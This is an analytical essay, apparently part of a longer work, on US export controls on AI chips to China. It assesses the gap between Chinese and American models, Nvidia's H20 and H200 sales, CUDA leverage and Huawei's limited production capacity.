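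Chinese models have stayed slightly behind American ones. Every model that led Epoch AI's index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated in spring 2026 that it was about eight months behind.

Other measures make the gap look almost closed. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026 and about 3% after DeepSeek's September release, according to the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The measures differ partly because they use different tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, CAISI measured 90% for V4 Pro and 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but scores that close to the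 maximum can't differ by much. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. A lag in months is probably a better guide to the gap than a percentage.

The gap also varies by skill and from month to month. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That same month the British and American governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). By September Kimi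 K3 had dropped to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to reach the level of one American model but trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

Culpan had expected a different weakness, censorship, to hold DeepSeek back. He thought a model trained under it could never reach general intelligence because it would lack whole areas of history. He also expected that DeepSeek could avoid the problem by specialising in maths and science. These tests largely cover those subjects, so the results can't settle whether censorship rules out general intelligence.

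A gap also does not prove that a lack of chips causes it. Chinese developers were already behind in 2023, when they could still buy H800s. In January 2025 both Ball and Winter-Levy thought the gap might widen once American companies had Nvidia's next generation of chips, but by late 2026 it had not clearly done so. One possible reason is distillation, or training a model on the output of a better one. Culpan thought DeepSeek had "borrowed" from other companies' models this way, and Ball pointed out that V3 often claimed to be an OpenAI product. The US government now accuses Chinese developers of distillation on an "industrial scale". Distillation would help them stay close behind American models even without the chips to overtake them. American companies also keep their strongest models private, so the real gap may be larger than public tests suggest.

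Chinese sources provide better evidence that chips matter. Liang estimated in an interview that DeepSeek needed four times the computing power to get comparable results, because its training methods and its use of data were each about half as efficient. According to Smith, several leading Chinese AI companies have since said publicly that a shortage of computing power is holding back their models. These companies may hope that complaining will bring looser controls or more state support. But in October 2026 China Daily, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, quoted the Tsinghua University computer scientist Tang Jie as saying that China still had to catch up in high-end chips. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

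A chip shortage should be most visible when a company has to serve many users. Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies use 60% to 80% of their computing power to run models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the month to early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, but this is weaker evidence of China's chip supply than it seems. DeepSeek publishes its main models for anyone to run, so foreign companies can offer them on chips that DeepSeek itself can't buy. CAISI likewise tested DeepSeek's models on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips.

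DeepSeek is meanwhile trying to reduce its need for Nvidia. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team said it had used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model that has already learned most of what it knows. It took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3, or about 0.2%, though newer models may need a larger share. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported at the time that Chinese chips ran models well but struggled with the much harder job of training them.

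Liang has told investors that training on Chinese chips is a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027.

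## Would selling Nvidia chips to China keep it dependent on American technology?

DeepSeek plans to train its next model on Huawei chips, an outcome that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Washington should fear. In early December 2026 he was still defending licensed sales to China as a way to preserve American influence and warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). This is the backfire argument applied to chips instead of AI models. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy local chips, and the local chipmakers use the money to improve.

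Culpan was in the room when Huang made this argument in answer to a journalist's question. In December 2025, Culpan wrote the strongest version of the argument he could in Culpium, then explained why he still thought selling the chips was a mistake.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the export limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant licences. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

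On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 does AI arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. It was still a generation behind Nvidia's best, and Counterpoint Research puts the throughput of the newer B200 at nearly three times the H200's. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* (2025) called this an "N-1" strategy, meaning Washington would let China buy the previous generation of chips to slow its switch to local ones.

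The Commerce Department turned the decision into a rule in January 2026. Officials now review applications case by case, and exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of its US sales. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The government's 25% became a tariff, which the importer pays when H200 chips made by TSMC in Taiwan enter the United States on their way to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

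### The case Culpan built

Culpan wrote that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are private companies that compete with each other and want the best tools they can get, though outsiders tend to imagine that Xi Jinping directs the whole economy. If these companies can't have Nvidia's chips, they will buy from Chinese designers such as Huawei, Cambricon and MetaX. Those chips are worse, but every Chinese company has to use them, so none falls behind its domestic rivals. The designers spend the revenue on research and equipment and slowly catch up with Nvidia. If Nvidia can sell to China, the big companies will choose its chips, and its Chinese competitors will lose the orders they need to grow.

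The next part of the case concerns CUDA, the software platform on which programmers build for Nvidia's chips. A company that has built its AI systems on CUDA can move to other chips, but it loses a lot of power and efficiency. If China's AI industry depended on CUDA, Washington could threaten to cut off access, and the threat alone might make Beijing more cooperative. The final argument is that Chinese companies will spend billions of dollars a year on chips anyway, and whatever they spend with Nvidia helps the American economy and reduces the trade deficit.

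Culpan rejected the conclusion, calling the chips "powerful digital weapons" that Washington was making available to its largest adversary. That goes further than his 2022 column, but he still doesn't say what China would do with them. He argues almost entirely about whether sales would create dependence and doesn't answer the point about money.

That point is weaker than it looks, because if Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers can make, an order from China may only replace one from somewhere else. IFP set out to assess this possibility. The government's share is also small so far. A 25% tariff on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 would come to about $600 million.

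### Can a foreign company keep the Chinese market?

Culpan wrote that he had never seen a foreign company establish "an unassailable position" in China. Local companies have worked hard to replace foreign ones in cars, pharmaceuticals and technology, and Beijing has helped push foreign companies out as soon as a local one could take their place.

This standard is too high. Nvidia dominated China's market for AI chips before the controls, and Microsoft's Windows has run most Chinese office computers for decades despite official campaigns to replace it. Either company could lose its position, but the case for selling doesn't depend on Nvidia keeping its position for ever. If sales kept Huawei small for another five years, they would achieve much of what supporters of the controls want.

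Culpan's point about Beijing has held up much better. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised licences for the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October.

The H200 met similar resistance. In March 2026 PC Gamer reported that China had approved imports and that Nvidia was restarting production. Two months later Huang accompanied Trump on a state visit to China, but Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026) reported that Nvidia still didn't know whether it would sell any H200s there. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were negligible in July, even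 though Washington had licensed more buyers. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing began to approve imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two anonymous sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion of revenue in the quarter to October. If the company had sold all 600,000 in that quarter, it would have received at most $4,000 a chip, and an H200 costs tens of thousands. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in another period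 or place, or the sources' number is too high.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who was briefly running Nvidia, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. Nvidia gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November after the disclosure of an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. The board reinstated him on 23 November, apparently at Trump's request (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. On 3 December senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggled chips and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

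Beijing appears to have understood the American plan, which Lutnick had announced on television. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of the Chinese debate, describes commentary in which officials see the H200 as an attempt to profit from older technology and make China dependent again. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted the chips anyway. The strongest version of the opposing argument, as Culpan presented it, was therefore right about what private companies want, but he was also right to reply that Beijing can overrule them.

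### How much leverage would CUDA give?

This kind of leverage weakens with use. Washington had already stopped H20 sales to China once, in April 2025, and a customer who suddenly loses a supplier has good reason to pay for a second one. Chips that China already has would also keep working after a ban, though their owners might lose software updates and could not buy more.

Renting chips to Chinese companies would give Washington a firmer hold than selling them. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre stay on CUDA, and the operator can cut them off the same day. But the November 2026 rule makes such renting harder. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million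 units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of computing power. About 760 H200s reach that limit. Washington was restricting the rental of H200s a few months after the first licensed ones had arrived in China. There may be security reasons for that, but it makes little sense as a plan to keep China on American technology.

CUDA may also be becoming less effective at keeping developers on Nvidia chips. Moving a program from CUDA to Huawei's software is the kind of tedious work that AI models increasingly do, as in CAISI's test of moving software between programming languages. Getting good performance out of an unfamiliar chip is probably harder than that test, but the cost of switching that Culpan described in 2025 is likely to fall.

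### Do Nvidia's chips help to make their own replacements?

Culpan also argued that Chinese companies would use Nvidia's chips to design and manufacture competing chips. His example was cuLitho, Nvidia's software for computational lithography.

A lithography machine shines light through a mask to print one layer of a chip. When the lines are narrower than the wavelength of the light, the light spreads and blurs the pattern, so engineers distort the shapes on the mask to make the blurred image come out right on the silicon. To find those shapes, a computer simulates how light passes through a trial mask, compares the result with the intended pattern, adjusts the mask and repeats until the two match. Chipmakers traditionally ran these calculations on ordinary processors. Nvidia promises on its website to speed them up "by orders of magnitude".

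SMIC would find this especially useful, because each extra mask in multi-patterning needs its own calculation. But that is a poor reason to stop Nvidia from selling hundreds of thousands of chips. When Nvidia introduced cuLitho in 2023, it said that 500 H100 systems, with 4,000 chips in total, could do the work of 40,000 systems with ordinary processors. Chinese companies already own far more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Faster calculations also can't make up for the EUV machines SMIC lacks, and Washington could withhold the software even if it allowed the chips.

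The argument works better in a more general form. Chinese companies with more computing power can train better AI models, which their engineers can use to design chips and write software for those chips. Culpan doesn't make this broader argument, and it would apply to anything else AI helps people do.

### Does denial only stifle?

Culpan's last reply was that a lack of foreign chips "was never a spur" for China's chip industry. He wrote that China had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the industry over at least 25 years, and had decided to build it before hearing of Nvidia. He concluded that cutting China off from better technology could "only stifle" the effort.

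The dates support Culpan's argument. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller writes that the Made in China 2025 plan aimed to reduce the imported share of the country's chips from 85% in 2015 to 30% in 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before it went on the Entity List. Cambricon was founded in 2016 and MetaX in 2020. All three designers that he named were therefore working on such chips before the October 2022 rule.

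Culpan doesn't answer the point about revenue, because the steel man was about what private companies buy and he replies about what the state wants. Beijing had wanted Chinese chips for decades, yet Nvidia still dominated the market. In the first half of 2025, nine years after Cambricon was founded, its revenue rose more than fortyfold to 2.88 billion yuan (about $400 million), and it made a profit. The AI boom and official pressure to buy local products contributed, but it is hard to believe that Cambricon would have grown so fast if its customers had been free to buy H200s. Customers' engineers also help chipmakers by finding faults and adapting software to the new chips.

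"Better technology" here covers both chipmaking machines and finished AI chips. The machines help SMIC produce chips, so denying them to China does stifle its industry. But finished AI chips compete with Huawei's, so keeping them out gives Huawei customers. A government could deny China the machines and still sell it the chips, as Washington has roughly tried to do since December 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Washington to allow neither sale. He also has a commercial interest, since his company competes with Chinese AI developers.

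*Backfire*, published in October 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the critics' case that American suppliers had lost sales because of restrictions on Huawei, while Huawei developed or found replacements with state support. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who used to lead AI research at Baidu, argued similarly that month in his newsletter *The Batch*. He wrote that China had greatly increased its investment in chips after the American restrictions, and that its willingness to keep Nvidia out showed it had progressed far enough to break away from American technology.

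Beijing's behaviour supports part of this. The government keeps foreign chips from companies that want them, evidently because it thinks protection helps Chinese chipmakers. If it is right, the American ban helped them too, and "only stifle" is wrong. But the same behaviour makes the ban matter less, because if Beijing would have kept out most of Nvidia's chips anyway, Huawei would have had a protected market without American help. The critics can reply that Beijing dared to block the chips only because three years of controls had given local suppliers time to develop usable ones. That can't be tested, but Huang's warning has less force now than it would have had in 2022.

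### How much can Huawei make?

The revenue argument also assumes that Nvidia's sales would replace Huawei's. This assumption is true only if Huawei can supply enough chips to meet demand. If Huawei already sells everything SMIC can produce, Chinese companies will buy H200s in addition to Huawei's chips, and Huawei will lose little.

Most of the evidence points to a shortage. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He used generous assumptions about Huawei's output, and Huawei's percentage falls because Nvidia is growing faster. McGuire supports the controls, and his forecasts compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales. It is fairer to Huawei to compare its output with Chinese demand. China used to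 account for 13% of Nvidia's revenue, according to PC Gamer. If Chinese customers would still take 13% of Nvidia's computing power, Huawei's 4% would cover less than a third of that demand. Cambricon and others add to the supply, but probably not enough to fill the gap.

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. If Reuters' sources are right, Beijing was holding back the same number of H200s in Hong Kong, and the H200 is faster than the 910C. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 is meant to do a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the H200's rate.

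Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910C chips, and SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that it had almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system but used about four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, but the system also needs more than five times as many chips, which are scarcer because SMIC's yields are low.

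Market share is a misleading measure of whether Chinese chipmakers can meet local demand. James's headline says that homemade chips "corner the China market", and according to Huang, Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen to zero by October 2025. But local companies can hold a whole market that foreigners have left and still not make enough for their customers. ByteDance and Alibaba would hardly be asking for H200s, a chip that dates from 2024, if Huawei could supply all they needed.

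The shortage supports a better reply to the revenue argument than any Culpan wrote. While SMIC can't meet demand, selling H200s would take few orders from Huawei and would give Chinese AI companies computing power they could not otherwise get. Smaller designers might suffer more, because customers who buy from them as a second choice would switch first. If SMIC learned to produce enough good chips, Nvidia's sales would take significant revenue from Huawei, but by then Beijing would have even less reason to allow those sales.
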